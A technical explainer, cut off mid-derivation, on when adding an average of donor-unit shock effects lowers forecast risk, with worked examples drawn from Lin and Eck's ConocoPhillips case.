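# When averaging estimates from many units lowers forecast risk for a new unit: the conditions on bias, variance and independence

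## The forecasting problem and the ideas it needs

Forecasters often fit a regression to the past data of one unit, such as a firm, a region or a group of patients, and use it to predict the next period. This method fails when the unit has just experienced an event unlike any in those data. If similar events have happened to other units, a forecaster can estimate the effect in each, average the estimates, and add the average to the forecast. Whether to expect this adjustment to make the forecast more or less accurate depends on conditions on bias, variance and independence that can be stated exactly.

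Suppose a firm's shares close at 50 dollars on a Friday and bad news about the firm comes out over the weekend. A regression on the last thirty trading days predicts a price of about 50 dollars for Monday, because nothing like the news happened on those days. An analyst then finds five earlier episodes in which comparable news hit comparable firms. On the next trading day, their shares closed 3, 8, 5, 2 and 7 dollars below what a regression for each firm would have predicted. The average shortfall is 5 dollars, so the analyst lowers the forecast to 45. These figures are invented, but Lin and Eck (2021) address this kind of situation in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*. They also mention a company that has to plan production after a brand crisis but has sales figures only from when business was good.

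In the example, the firm in trouble is the *new unit*, and the five earlier episodes are the *donor units*, which together make up the *donor pool*. An episode qualifies as a donor because its outcome is already on record, and it can come from the same firm. To forecast the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips in March 2020, Lin and Eck used five earlier shocks to the same company. The *unit effect* is the quantity that varies from unit to unit and that the forecaster borrows from the donors, here the change in price due to the news. The *unadjusted forecast* is 50 dollars, the *donor average* is minus 5 dollars, and their sum, 45 dollars, is the *adjusted forecast*.

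### The model in words and symbols

Each unit has a regression of its own. Today's value equals a constant, plus some fraction of yesterday's value, plus the contribution of other variables that the forecaster already has in hand (a market index, say, or the oil price), plus the unit effect if the shock has just struck, plus noise. For unit $i$ in period $t$, Lin and Eck's model is

$$y_{i,t} = \eta_i + \phi_i\, y_{i,t-1} + \theta_i' x_{i,t} + \alpha_i D_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

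Here $\eta_i$ is the constant, $\phi_i$ the weight on the previous value, $\theta_i$ the coefficients on the other variables $x_{i,t}$, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ the noise. The switch $D_{i,t}$ equals 1 in the first period after the shock and 0 otherwise, so the unit effect $\alpha_i$ enters only once. The new unit is numbered 0 and the donors 1 to $n$, and $T$ is the new unit's last period before the shock.

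The forecaster has observed the new unit only in periods when $D_{0,t}$ is zero. Least squares can estimate $\eta_0$, $\phi_0$ and $\theta_0$ from that history, but it cannot estimate $\alpha_0$, which the next forecast needs, however long the history is. This is a milder form of the cold-start problem that Pick and Timmermann (2024) describe in *Panel Data Forecasting*, where a unit has no history at all, as with the first market price of a company about to list its shares.

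To make the donors informative about $\alpha_0$, the model treats all the unit effects, including the new unit's, as random draws from a common distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The mean is the expected effect, and the variance, called the *between-unit variance*, measures how much the true effects differ from one another. Lin and Eck assume only that the distribution has a mean and a variance, not that it has a particular shape. The effects can differ, so one firm may lose 2 dollars and another 8, but before the outcomes are observed, no unit is more likely than another to have the larger loss. This is a strong assumption, and Lin and Eck also give a version in which the expected effect depends on a unit's characteristics.

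Nobody observes a donor's true effect either. The regression for donor $i$ gives an estimate $\hat\alpha_i$, which misses $\alpha_i$ by some error because the noise on the day of the shock mixes with the effect. The variance of that error is the *sampling variance*. So the five shortfalls in the example differ for two reasons, because the firms really lost different amounts and because each estimate is imprecise. With $\hat\alpha$ for the donor average, the two forecasts are

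$$\hat y_{\text{unadj}} = \hat\eta_0 + \hat\phi_0\, y_{0,T} + \hat\theta_0' x_{0,T+1}, \qquad \hat y_{\text{adj}} = \hat y_{\text{unadj}} + \hat\alpha .$$

They share every term but the last.

### Forecast risk, bias and variance

*Forecast risk* is the expected squared difference between forecast and outcome, $E(\hat y_{0,T+1} - y_{0,T+1})^2$, also known as the mean squared error of the forecast. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one miss of 10 dollars counts as much as four misses of 5. Because risk is an average over the possible values of the noise and the unit effects, an adjustment that lowers it can still make the forecast worse on a particular Monday. If the price of the firm in the example barely moves, the analyst would have done better to stay at 50.

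Mean squared error has two sources. The *bias* of an estimate is the gap between its expected value and the quantity it aims at; its *variance* is the expected squared distance from its own expected value. Suppose the expected effect is a loss of 5 dollars, $\mu = -5$, and some method of estimation yields either $-6$ or $-2$, each half the time. Its expected value is $-4$, so the bias is 1 dollar. Both possible results lie 2 dollars from $-4$, so the variance is 4. The squared errors around the true value of $-5$ are 1 and 9, and their mean is 5, which is the squared bias of 1 plus the variance of 4. The split holds for any estimate $\hat\alpha$ with a finite variance:

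$$E(\hat\alpha - \mu)^2 = \big(E\hat\alpha - \mu\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat\alpha).$$

Leaving the forecast unadjusted amounts to estimating the effect as zero. That estimate has no variance, but it has a bias of 5 dollars and therefore a mean squared error of 25. The crude method in the example has a much lower mean squared error, even though it is biased and noisy. If the expected effect were only 1 dollar, the zero estimate would have a mean squared error of 1, and a donor average with a variance of 4 would do worse even if it were unbiased.

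The forecast requires $\alpha_0$, the effect in this particular firm, but the donors provide information only about $\mu$, the expected effect in a firm of this kind. Lin and Eck note that, in general, the donor average does not converge in any sense to the new unit's actual effect. Adding donors makes the estimate of $\mu$ more precise but does not reduce the distance between $\alpha_0$ and $\mu$. When applied to a donor average in this literature, "unbiased" means unbiased for the expected effect. The aim is to lower forecast risk, and averaging is not guaranteed to recover the firm's actual effect.

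### Two comparisons

Whether the donor average is worth using depends on what the forecaster would use instead, and published results compare it with two different alternatives.

In the share-price case, the forecaster has no estimate of the effect from the new unit itself, so the alternative to the donor average is an estimate of zero, which leaves the forecast unadjusted. Wang and Eck (2026) state in *postshock*, a paper on software for the method, that Lin and Eck's theory compares the adjusted forecast only with the unadjusted one.

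Most research on forecasting with panel data (records of the same variables for many units over many periods) assumes that the new unit already has some data on the coefficient in question, though not much, so the alternative to averaging across units is the unit's own noisy estimate. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compare forecasts from each unit's own regression with forecasts from a *merged regression*, which is fitted to the data of all units together and which econometricians call the pooled estimator. They find that which forecasts are more accurate depends on the accuracy lost by ignoring differences between units and on the estimation error in the separate regressions, which shrinks as each unit's history grows.

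The share example shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose that $\mu = -5$ as before, the between-unit variance is 5.5, and the sampling variance is 1 for each of five mutually independent donors. The donor average then has a variance of $(5.5 + 1)/5 = 1.3$. As an estimate of the firm's actual effect, zero has an expected squared error of $25 + 5.5 = 30.5$, while the donor average has one of $1.3 + 5.5 = 6.8$, so adjusting is clearly better than not adjusting. Now suppose that the donors and their data are the same, but the firm had been through such news once before. Suppose also that its effect is the same each time, and that its own regression therefore gives an estimate with a sampling variance of 4. Replacing that estimate with the donor average would raise the expected squared error from 4 to 6.8.

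Whether the donor average improves on making no adjustment depends mainly on the size of the expected effect, $\mu$. Differences between units matter only through the error they add to the donor average, which shrinks as the donor pool grows. When the donor average is compared with the unit's own estimate instead, $\mu$ drops out and the between-unit variance counts in full, however many donors there are. The familiar warning against pooling units that differ a good deal applies to this second comparison. For example, *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (2025) studies the choice between merged and separate regressions and cautions that the merged regression can be severely biased unless the units' slopes are the same or very similar. A forecaster who has no estimate for the new unit may lose a useful adjustment by applying that warning to the first comparison. It is also a mistake to discard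 the new unit's own data because the donor average greatly improves on the unadjusted forecast.

### The three conditions

For the first comparison, Lin and Eck's results come down to three requirements on the donor average.

1. Its expected value equals the expected effect in the new unit.
2. Its variance is smaller than the square of that expected effect.
3. It is statistically independent of the new unit, meaning of the new unit's data and of its effect.

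Together, these conditions guarantee that the adjusted forecast has lower risk than the unadjusted one. In the share example the second condition holds, since 1.3 is far below 25. The first would fail if the five donors were small firms, the new unit were a large one, and large firms lost less on such news. The third might fail if a donor episode fell within the thirty days used for the firm's own regression, because one market-wide disturbance could then distort both the unadjusted forecast and the donor average. The first condition is not strictly necessary, because a slightly biased donor average can still lower the risk if its variance is small enough.

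### Where the ideas come from

The idea that coefficients differ between units but come from one distribution is about as old as panel econometrics. Hsiao and Pesaran (2004) review its main forms in *Random Coefficient Panel Data Models*. In the type of model that goes back to Hildreth and Houck in 1968, the coefficients are drawn anew each period. In Swamy's 1970 model, the version that carries over to unit effects, each unit's coefficients are drawn once and then stay fixed. Lindley and Smith arrived at a formally equivalent model in 1972 from a Bayesian approach, in which the common distribution represents what one knows about a unit before seeing its data. The donor average also has a forerunner in the mean group estimator, which Pesaran and Smith proposed in 1995 to estimate the mean coefficient by taking the simple average of the least-squares estimates from separate regressions. Such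 averages were only later used to estimate the effect in one further unit.

Forecasters working with panel data had meanwhile spent years studying whether to pool units or model each one separately. Pick and Timmermann recount that early studies often found that pooled regressions forecast better. Other researchers found that the better method varied by application, and in simulations much of this variation was due to how strongly the coefficients differed between units.

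*Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (Lundquist and Eck, 2024) traces the term "donor pool" to synthetic control, a method for estimating the effect of a policy by building a weighted combination of comparison units. When Abadie and colleagues studied California's tobacco-control program in 2010, their donors were states without a large program of that kind, and they used the weighted combination to estimate what California might have looked like without its program. Lin and Eck instead use donors that the shock did hit, and they average the estimated effects rather than the outcomes.

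Forecasters had also added corrections to forecasts before. Clements and Hendry analysed "intercept corrections" in the 1990s, but these typically use an error already seen in the series itself, so they cannot help with the first forecast after the news. Lin and Eck circulated their method in August 2020 and published it in the *International Journal of Forecasting* the following year. Lundquist and Eck have since extended it from the level of a series to its volatility, and Wang and Eck have extended it to a wider family of time-series models and to forecasts several steps ahead. However, Wang and Eck point out that the guarantee of lower risk covers the autoregressive model for the level of a series, written out above, and does not automatically apply to these extensions.

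## How the effect is estimated in each donor and averaged

Lin and Eck estimate the unit effect in a donor by fitting the donor's autoregression by least squares, with the switch $D_{i,t}$ as one more explanatory variable. The coefficient on this switch, which econometricians call an indicator or dummy variable, is the estimate $\hat\alpha_i$. Because the indicator singles out one observation, the coefficient equals the error in predicting the shock period with the donor's autoregression fitted to the other periods.

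### The indicator coefficient is a forecast error

Let $s$ be the donor's shock period, and let the vector $z_{i,t}$ hold the constant, the previous value and the other variables for period $t$. Least squares looks for the coefficients $b$ on these variables, and the coefficient $a$ on the indicator, that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible:

$$\sum_{t \neq s} \big(y_{i,t} - z_{i,t}'b\big)^2 + \big(y_{i,s} - z_{i,s}'b - a\big)^2 .$$

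The coefficient $a$ appears only in the last term. Whatever $b$ is, setting $a = y_{i,s} - z_{i,s}'b$ makes that term zero, so the shock period has no influence on the choice of $b$. Least squares therefore picks the $b$ that best fits the other periods, exactly as if someone had deleted the shock period from the data. With $\hat\beta_i$ for that choice,

$$\hat\alpha_i = y_{i,s} - z_{i,s}'\hat\beta_i ,$$

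which is the outcome in the shock period minus its prediction from the other periods.

Suppose a share price changes by 1, 0, −1 and 2 dollars on four ordinary days and by −7 dollars on the day of the shock. If the regression contains only a constant and the shock-day indicator, the constant is the mean of the four ordinary days, 0.5, and the indicator coefficient is −7.5. Without the indicator, the constant is the mean of all five days, −1, and the residual on the shock day is −6, so using that residual as the estimated effect understates the fall by 1.50 dollars.

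Salkever (1976), in *The use of dummy variables to compute predictions*, used indicators to obtain forecasts, forecast errors and confidence intervals. Gagales, in *The Use of Dummy in Econometric Forecasting*, proves the identity much as above and notes that it also holds for generalised least squares and instrumental variables. The same method gives the new unit's unadjusted forecast. The forecaster adds a row for the coming period, enters zero for the unknown outcome and gives the row its own indicator. The indicator's coefficient is then zero minus the prediction, so reversing its sign gives the forecast, and the regression also reports a standard error. Giles (2022), in *Some Consequences of Including Impulse-Indicator Dummy Variables in Econometric Models*, says that adding an indicator for an observation is equivalent to dropping it, and that this result is well known but practitioners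 frequently overlook it.

Econometricians have mostly used such coefficients to find where a model stops fitting the data. In *Dummy Variables and Predictive Tests for Structural Change*, Dufour (1980) added a separate indicator for each of the 28 quarters from 1970 to 1976 to an equation that explained changes in US national product by changes in the money stock and government spending. Only two of the 28 coefficients were clearly significant, and without those two quarters the standard tests no longer detected a change in the equation. Lin and Eck's method instead uses the coefficient from one unit as an estimate for another.

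The donor average is therefore an average of past forecast errors. For ConocoPhillips, Lin and Eck fitted regressions to thirty trading days before each shock and obtained these estimates, in inflation-adjusted dollars per share:

| Earlier shock to ConocoPhillips | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| March 2008, collapse of Bear Stearns | −0.92 |
| September 2008, government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | −7.06 |
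| September 2008, collapse of Lehman Brothers | −5.78 |
| September 2008, closure of Washington Mutual | −6.40 |
| November 2014, oil-supply shock caused by OPEC | −4.21 |

The simple average of the estimates is −4.87 dollars. Each estimate covers only the part of the fall in the share price left unexplained by the other variables in the regression, which are a stock-market index, the oil price, a dollar index and a short-term interest rate. Without the market index, the estimated effect would include some of the general fall in share prices. The donors and the new unit therefore need the same explanatory variables. Otherwise, the forecaster will add the errors from one kind of forecast to a different kind.

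When a donor's data continue beyond the shock, the shock-period value is still the "previous value" for the next period, even though the indicator removes it as an outcome to be explained. If the shock was large, the row for that next period can strongly influence $\hat\phi_i$. The indicator's coefficient is also no longer the error of a forecast that anyone could have made at the time, because the regression has used later data. Ending each donor's sample at the shock period avoids both problems but discards some observations.

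### How precise one donor's estimate is

In the shock period the outcome is $z_{i,s}'\beta_i + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_{i,s}$, where $\beta_i$ holds the true coefficients. Subtracting the prediction and the true effect leaves the error of the estimate:

$$\hat\alpha_i - \alpha_i = \varepsilon_{i,s} - z_{i,s}'\big(\hat\beta_i - \beta_i\big).$$

One part of the error is the noise in the shock period itself, and the rest comes from not knowing the donor's ordinary coefficients exactly. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every period and is independent from one period to the next, the two parts are independent when the regressors are fixed, and their variances add. Dufour gives the result, which in the present notation is

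$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\alpha_i \mid \alpha_i) = k_i\sigma^2, \qquad k_i = 1 + z_{i,s}'\Big(\sum_{t\neq s} z_{i,t}z_{i,t}'\Big)^{-1} z_{i,s}.$$

The second term of $k_i$ cannot be negative, so $k_i$ is at least 1. In an autoregression the previous value is random, so Lin and Eck use the expected value of $k_i$. Using the previous value as a predictor also slightly biases the estimates in short series.

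With a constant and one other variable $x$, and $m$ periods besides the shock period,

$$k_i = 1 + \frac{1}{m} + \frac{(x_{i,s} - \bar x_i)^2}{\sum_{t\neq s}(x_{i,t} - \bar x_i)^2}.$$

If $m$ is 30 and $x$ is at its mean in the shock period, $k_i$ is 1.03, so estimating the coefficients adds almost nothing to the variance. If $x$ is four standard deviations from its mean, $k_i$ rises to about 1.57. Shocks that matter often move the explanatory variables too, so a donor's regression may have to predict far outside the range of its data in the shock period.

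Short samples with many variables can make the factor $k$ even larger. Gagales fitted an equation for the demand for money in Greece to annual data from 1966 to 1981, and its forecast for 1982 was 5.3 per cent too low. The squared error was 10.35 times the estimated noise variance and 4.68 times the estimated variance of the indicator coefficient. Dividing the first of these published test statistics by the second gives a $k$ of about 2.2, so more than half of the coefficient's sampling variance came from uncertainty about the ordinary coefficients.

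A longer history reduces only that part. As $m$ grows, $k_i$ falls towards 1 and the sampling variance towards $\sigma^2$. Hendry and Santos (2003), in *Regression Models with Data-based Indicator Variables*, describe the coefficient as unbiased but inconsistent, meaning that its average over repeated samples is correct but it does not converge to the true effect as the sample grows. In the limit it equals the true effect plus the noise of that one period, because even a very long history of normal days contains no information about what else moved the share on the day of the shock.

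The standard error in the regression output relies on an estimate of $\sigma^2$ from the other periods, because the residual in the shock period is zero by construction. If markets are more turbulent than usual on the day of the shock, even apart from the news in question, the standard error is too small, and we can't detect this from that donor's regression.

### The variance of the average

If the noise is unrelated to the size of the true effect, the between-unit variance and the sampling variance add up, and the total for one donor is $\tau^2 + k_i\sigma^2$. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. For $n$ independent donors with equal weights, therefore,

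$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\alpha) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\tau^2 + k_i\sigma^2\big) = \frac{\tau^2 + k\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $k$ is now the mean of the $k_i$. If the donors are correlated, their covariances have to be added. Averaging does what a longer history cannot, because each new donor brings a separate draw of the noise in a shock period. With twice as many donors of the same quality, the variance is half as large.

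The preprint that Lin and Eck circulated in August 2020 contains a different formula for the simple average. In the notation used here it is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{n^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i ,$$

with the between-unit variance divided by $n^2$ instead of $n$. This is a slip, as the preprint's own formula for an average with weights $w_i$ shows:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\hat\alpha_i\Big) = \tau^2\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2 + \sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2 k_i .$$

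When every weight equals $1/n$, the squared weights sum to $n \times 1/n^2 = 1/n$, so the first term becomes $\tau^2/n$. The preprint's appendix calls for the same substitution, but its result omits the sum over donors. As a check, without noise the donor average is the mean of $n$ independent draws from a distribution with variance $\tau^2$, so its variance is $\tau^2/n$.

The share example has a between-unit variance of 5.5, a sampling variance of 1 and five donors. The correct variance of the donor average is therefore 1.3, but the printed formula gives 0.42. The error does not affect the preprint's conclusion about large donor pools, since both variances go to zero as $n$ grows. In small pools whose effects differ widely, however, the printed formula makes the donor average look much more precise than it is.

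A forecaster can estimate the variance without separating its two parts. If the donors are independent and share the same expected effect, the sample variance of the $n$ estimates, divided by $n$, is an unbiased estimate of $\operatorname{Var}(\hat\alpha)$. This holds even if some donors are noisier than others or the day of the shock was unusually turbulent, because extra noise also increases the spread of the estimates. For the five ConocoPhillips estimates, the sample variance is 6.0, so the estimated variance of the average is 1.2.

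Lin and Eck report a variance of only 0.42 for the same average. They repeatedly simulated new noise for each donor while keeping the five donors and their estimated effects fixed, so their figure measures sampling variance and leaves out the differences between the true effects. This implies a sampling variance of about 2.1 per donor ($5 \times 0.42$), which leaves 3.9 of the 6.0 for the between-unit variance. Five estimates, three of them from a single month, are too few for much confidence in this split. Still, the standard error of the average as an estimate of the expected effect is probably closer to 1.10 dollars than to 0.65.

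Hendry and Santos reach a similar conclusion about averaging within one series. They combine many indicators into a single weighted index and show that its coefficient can be consistent, provided new shocks keep arriving as the sample grows. With equal weights and no other variables, this coefficient is the plain average of the separate indicator coefficients. The individual effects may differ from the common value as long as the differences average to zero.

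### Older ways of correcting a forecast with past errors

Economic forecasters commonly use an *intercept correction*, which usually means adding the model's latest error for a series to the next forecast of that series to put the model "back on track". Clements and Hendry (1995), in *Macro-Economic Forecasting and Modelling*, list it among the ways to reduce forecast errors and show that forecasts are biased if the constant in the true process shifts and the model's constant does not. The correction is meant to repair this bias, which persists and usually grows as the forecasts reach further ahead.

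Suppose the constant shifts by $c$ in period $T$ and stays there, and ignore the error in the estimated coefficients. The model's error in period $T$ is $c + \varepsilon_T$. Without a correction, the next error is $c + \varepsilon_{T+1}$, whose expected square is $c^2 + \sigma^2$. With the correction, the shift cancels and the error is $\varepsilon_{T+1} - \varepsilon_T$, whose expected square is $2\sigma^2$. The correction therefore lowers the risk if $c^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2$. If nothing has shifted, the correction doubles the error variance, a well-known result that Hendry and Santos rederive. They trace the doubling to the assumption that the shift continues into the forecast period. Giving the last observation its own indicator, without carrying the coefficient forward, adds very little to the error variance.

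An intercept correction and a donor average thus both use the coefficient on an indicator for one period, but they are useful at different times. The firm has no error that reflects the weekend's news until Monday evening. Even then, adding Monday's error to Tuesday's forecast would count the shock twice, because in Lin and Eck's model the effect enters only once and its later consequences reach the price through the previous value. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, identify unanticipated shifts in the level of a series as the main cause of forecast failure and note that some models cope better than others, "at least after the break has occurred". Donors can help before the break, provided that the forecaster knows an event has taken place and can recognise similar ones.

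When the shift persists, an intercept correction estimates it from the series' own shock, so differences between units do not matter. But this estimate uses only one observation, so it has the full noise variance. The donor average reduces the noise by averaging over $n$ observations, but the forecast error still includes the difference between the new unit's effect and the expected effect.

Lundquist and Eck distinguish "automated" corrections, which use past errors to offset a persistent fault in the model, from "discretionary" ones, which try to allow for an event still to come. They count their own use of donors as discretionary. *Forecasting the Covid-19 recession and recovery* (Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic, 2022), which dates from the spring of 2020, takes a closely related approach. Its models predict economic growth from indicators that appear more often than the growth figures,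 and no such model had a pandemic in its data. One of the paper's remedies was to adjust the forecasts by amounts similar to the models' errors during the 2008 financial crisis and the recovery from it.

In their VoxEU column, they justify the choice of episode by noting that interest rates were again near zero, which left monetary policy less room to help, and that uncertainty played a major role in both recessions. They found the earlier errors informative "at least for 2020Q1". This is limited support, since lockdowns in Europe and North America covered only the last weeks of that quarter.

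The correction, as Lundquist and Eck describe it, used proportional misses, whereas Lin and Eck add a donor average in the units of the series. The choice matters whenever donors differ in size. A fall of 5 dollars is a quarter of the price of a 20-dollar share but a twentieth of the price of a 100-dollar share, and an average in dollars treats the two as the same effect.

The financial crisis is also a donor pool with a single episode. With $n = 1$, the variance of each error carried over is the full $\tau^2 + k\sigma^2$. The forecaster cannot estimate this variance from the spread of the donor estimates, because that takes at least two estimates. The case for the correction therefore has to rely on an economic argument that the two recessions were alike.

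## How adjustment changes forecast risk: the variance condition

The two forecasts differ only by the donor average, $\hat\alpha$. If the donor average has mean $\mu$ and is independent of the new unit, adding it lowers the forecast risk by exactly $\mu^2 - V$, where $V = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\alpha)$. The adjustment therefore helps when the standard error of the average is smaller than the size of the expected effect, and hurts when it is larger.

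### Subtracting one risk from the other

The outcome for the new unit consists of an ordinary part, which its own regression can estimate, plus the unit effect $\alpha_0$ and the noise. Let $u$ be the error in estimating the ordinary part, less the noise in the forecast period:

$$u = (\hat\eta_0-\eta_0) + (\hat\phi_0-\phi_0)\,y_{0,T} + (\hat\theta_0-\theta_0)'x_{0,T+1} - \varepsilon_{0,T+1}.$$

The unadjusted forecast also misses the whole unit effect, while the adjusted forecast puts $\hat\alpha$ in its place. Taking each error as forecast minus outcome gives

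$$e_{\text{unadj}} = u - \alpha_0, \qquad e_{\text{adj}} = u - \alpha_0 + \hat\alpha .$$

The square of the second error is

$$e_{\text{adj}}^2 = (u-\alpha_0)^2 + 2\hat\alpha(u-\alpha_0) + \hat\alpha^2 .$$

Its first term is the square of the unadjusted error. Subtracting the expected squares removes that term and leaves the risk reduction, the unadjusted risk minus the adjusted risk:

$$E(e_{\text{unadj}}^2) - E(e_{\text{adj}}^2) = 2E(\hat\alpha\,\alpha_0) - 2E(\hat\alpha\,u) - E(\hat\alpha^2).$$

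Three facts turn this into the formula:

- Because $\hat\alpha$ is independent of $\alpha_0$ and both have mean $\mu$, the expected product $E(\hat\alpha\,\alpha_0)$ is $\mu^2$.
- Because $\hat\alpha$ is also independent of $u$, the expected product $E(\hat\alpha\,u)$ is $\mu E(u)$. This is zero if the regression gets the ordinary part right on average.
- The mean square of any variable is its variance plus its squared mean, so $E(\hat\alpha^2) = V + \mu^2$.

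The risk reduction is therefore $2\mu^2 - 0 - (V+\mu^2)$, or

$$\text{risk reduction} = \mu^2 - V .$$

Now suppose that the donor average has some other mean $m$, for instance because the donors differ systematically from the new unit. The same steps give $2m\mu - V - m^2$, which rearranges to

$$\text{risk reduction} = \mu^2 - V - (m-\mu)^2 .$$

The first term is the mean squared error of estimating $\mu$ as zero, and the last two terms sum to the mean squared error of $\hat\alpha$ as an estimate of $\mu$. Comparing the two forecasts of $y_{0,T+1}$ is therefore equivalent to comparing these two estimates of $\mu$.

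Lin and Eck build up to this result from their Lemma 1, which covers any estimate of the effect that is independent of the new unit's data. The lemma gives the risk reduction as $E(\alpha_0^2) - E(\hat\alpha-\alpha_0)^2$, so adjusting helps if the new unit's effect is closer, in mean square, to the donor average than to zero. The proof omits the noise in the forecast period, but this doesn't affect the result because the noise adds the same amount to the risks with and without adjustment.

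Proposition 3 applies the lemma to the model in which all units have the same expected effect. Adjustment then reduces the risk by $\mu^2 - V$, so it lowers the risk when $V < \mu^2$. Proposition 4 gives the matching condition for the model in which the expected effect depends on a unit's characteristics. There $\mu$ is the new unit's own expected effect, and the donor weights must give the average that mean. A simple average usually has a different mean in this model, so Lin and Eck give the longer formula with the squared bias for that case. Both propositions present the variance condition as sufficient. It is also necessary when the average has mean $\mu$, because $\mu^2 - V$ is negative if $V$ exceeds $\mu^2$, and adjusting then raises the risk.

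The requirement that $E(u)$ be zero is easy to overlook because it concerns the new unit's own regression, not the donors. If the ordinary part of the forecast is too high by $b$ on average, the risk reduction changes by $-2mb$. Suppose $\mu = m = 2$ and $V = 1.4$, so that adjusting would lower the risk by 2.6 if $E(u)$ were zero. If the regression already forecasts 1 too high on average, the unadjusted forecast is 1 too low on average and the adjusted forecast is 1 too high. The two biases are equally large, so the donor average adds only its variance and the risk rises by 1.4. An adjustment can therefore help one baseline forecast but not another, as Wang and Eck found in practice when they combined donor adjustments with a different regression for the new unit.

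### Why the new unit's own deviation drops out

The between-unit variance $\tau^2$ appears in the formula only through $V$. To see what happens to the rest of it, suppose that $u$ has mean zero and is independent of the new unit's effect. The two risks are then

$$E(e_{\text{unadj}}^2) = E(u^2) + \tau^2 + \mu^2, \qquad E(e_{\text{adj}}^2) = E(u^2) + \tau^2 + V .$$

The new unit's effect differs from the expected effect by $\alpha_0 - \mu$, and neither forecast contains any information about this difference. It adds $\tau^2$ to both risks, so it cancels when one subtracts the adjusted forecast's risk from the unadjusted forecast's. The result is $\mu^2 - V$, where $\mu^2$ is the risk added by ignoring the expected effect and $V$ is the risk added by estimating it imprecisely.

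Adding the donor average can therefore lower forecast risk even when it is a poor estimate of the new unit's effect. If $\tau$ is 3 and $\mu$ is 2, even a perfect estimate of $\mu$ will typically miss the new unit's effect by more than $\mu$. Adding that estimate to the forecast still lowers the risk by 4, because the average error is even larger without it.

"On average" here includes the average over possible new units. For a unit with a given effect $\alpha_0$, the expected reduction in squared error is

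$$2\mu\alpha_0 - \mu^2 - V ,$$

which can be negative even when $\mu^2 - V$ is positive. If $\mu$ is positive, the adjustment helps units whose effect exceeds $\mu/2 + V/(2\mu)$ and hurts the others. With $\mu = 2$ and $V = 1.4$, the dividing line is 1.35. If the effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, about 59 per cent of units lie above it. The adjustment makes the forecast worse in expectation for the other 41 per cent, including all units whose effect has the opposite sign, but their losses are smaller in total than the gains of the rest.

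A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the condition held. When Wang and Eck reran the ConocoPhillips forecast for 9 March 2020 with their software, the unadjusted forecast was 10.66 dollars too high. Subtracting a simple average of 4.98 dollars reduced the error to 5.68 dollars. The squared error fell by 81, although the formula, with 4.98 in place of $\mu$, gives an expected reduction below 25. The actual reduction was larger because the shares fell by about twice the donor average. If they had closed less than 2.49 dollars below the unadjusted forecast, which is half the adjustment, the same donor average would have made the forecast worse.

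### How many donors the condition requires

With $n$ independent donors and equal weights, $V$ is $(\tau^2 + k\sigma^2)/n$, as derived above. Putting this into $V < \mu^2$ and solving for $n$ gives the minimum size of the donor pool:

$$n > \frac{\tau^2 + k\sigma^2}{\mu^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance of a single donor's estimate around the expected effect $\mu$, so the required number of donors grows with the square of the ratio of that estimate's standard deviation to $\mu$. If the standard deviation equals the expected effect, adjusting with one donor leaves forecast risk unchanged, and two donors are enough to lower it. If the standard deviation is three times the expected effect, the forecaster needs at least ten.

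Suppose that $\mu = 2$, $\tau^2 = 9$ and $k\sigma^2 = 5$. One donor's estimate has a variance of 14, and the donor average has $V = 14/n$. Adjusting lowers the risk only if the number of donors exceeds $14/4 = 3.5$, so at least four are needed. (With the faulty variance formula in the 2020 preprint, three would seem to be enough, because the formula gives a $V$ of 2.67 instead of 4.67.) If the new unit's regression is as precise as the donors' regressions, $E(u^2)$ is also 5, and the unadjusted forecast has a risk of $5 + 9 + 4 = 18$. With two donors, $V$ is 7, and adjusting raises the risk by 3, to 21. Adjusting with four donors lowers the risk by 0.5, to 17.5, and with ten donors by 2.6, to 15.4. No number of donors can lower it by more than 4, because a risk of 14 remains even if the forecaster knows $\mu$ exactly.

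In the invented share example, by contrast, the minimum number of donors is $6.5/25 = 0.26$, so any single donor is enough. The minimum is nearly the same for the real ConocoPhillips estimates, which have a sample variance of 6.0 and a squared average of 23.7, a ratio of about 0.25. For the forecasts that borrowed errors from the 2008 financial crisis alone, $n$ was 1, so the expected error in such a recession had to exceed the standard deviation of the error from one episode to meet the condition.

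If $\mu$ is zero, the adjustment raises the risk by $V$, because it adds noise to a forecast that was already right on average. More donors shrink this increase but never turn it into a reduction. The expected effect can be zero even when the individual effects are large, for example if mergers raise some firms' share prices and lower others' by similar amounts. If $\mu$ is not zero, $V$ eventually falls below $\mu^2$ as independent donors accumulate, which is why Lin and Eck conclude that adjustment is preferable in large donor pools whenever the expected effect is not zero.

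Lin and Eck's simulations show how much pool size matters at different levels of between-unit variation. The simulated effects averaged 52, and they varied the standard deviation from 5 to 100, excluding differences due to the units' characteristics. At a standard deviation of 5, adding the simple average of five donors cut the mean absolute miss from 53.2 to 15.9. Using 25 donors brought a similar improvement, from 47.8 to 14.8, because $V$ was already tiny compared with $\mu^2$ with five donors.

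At a standard deviation of 100, $V$ is at least $100^2/5 = 2{,}000$ with five donors, against a $\mu^2$ of about 2,700. The formula predicts a reduction of at most about 700 from a risk of more than 12,700. The simulated mean miss was 85.7 without the adjustment and 87.3 with it. This is consistent with the prediction, because Lin and Eck ran only 30 replications and the standard errors of these means are about 12. They found no statistical evidence that the number of donors affected forecast accuracy, as expected when $V$ is small relative to $\mu^2$ at one end of the range and $\tau^2$ is much larger than the other terms at the other end.

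### Adding only part of the average

A forecaster does not have to choose between adding the whole donor average and adding nothing. Suppose the forecaster adds $c\hat\alpha$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. This quantity has mean $c\mu$ and variance $c^2V$, so the general formula gives

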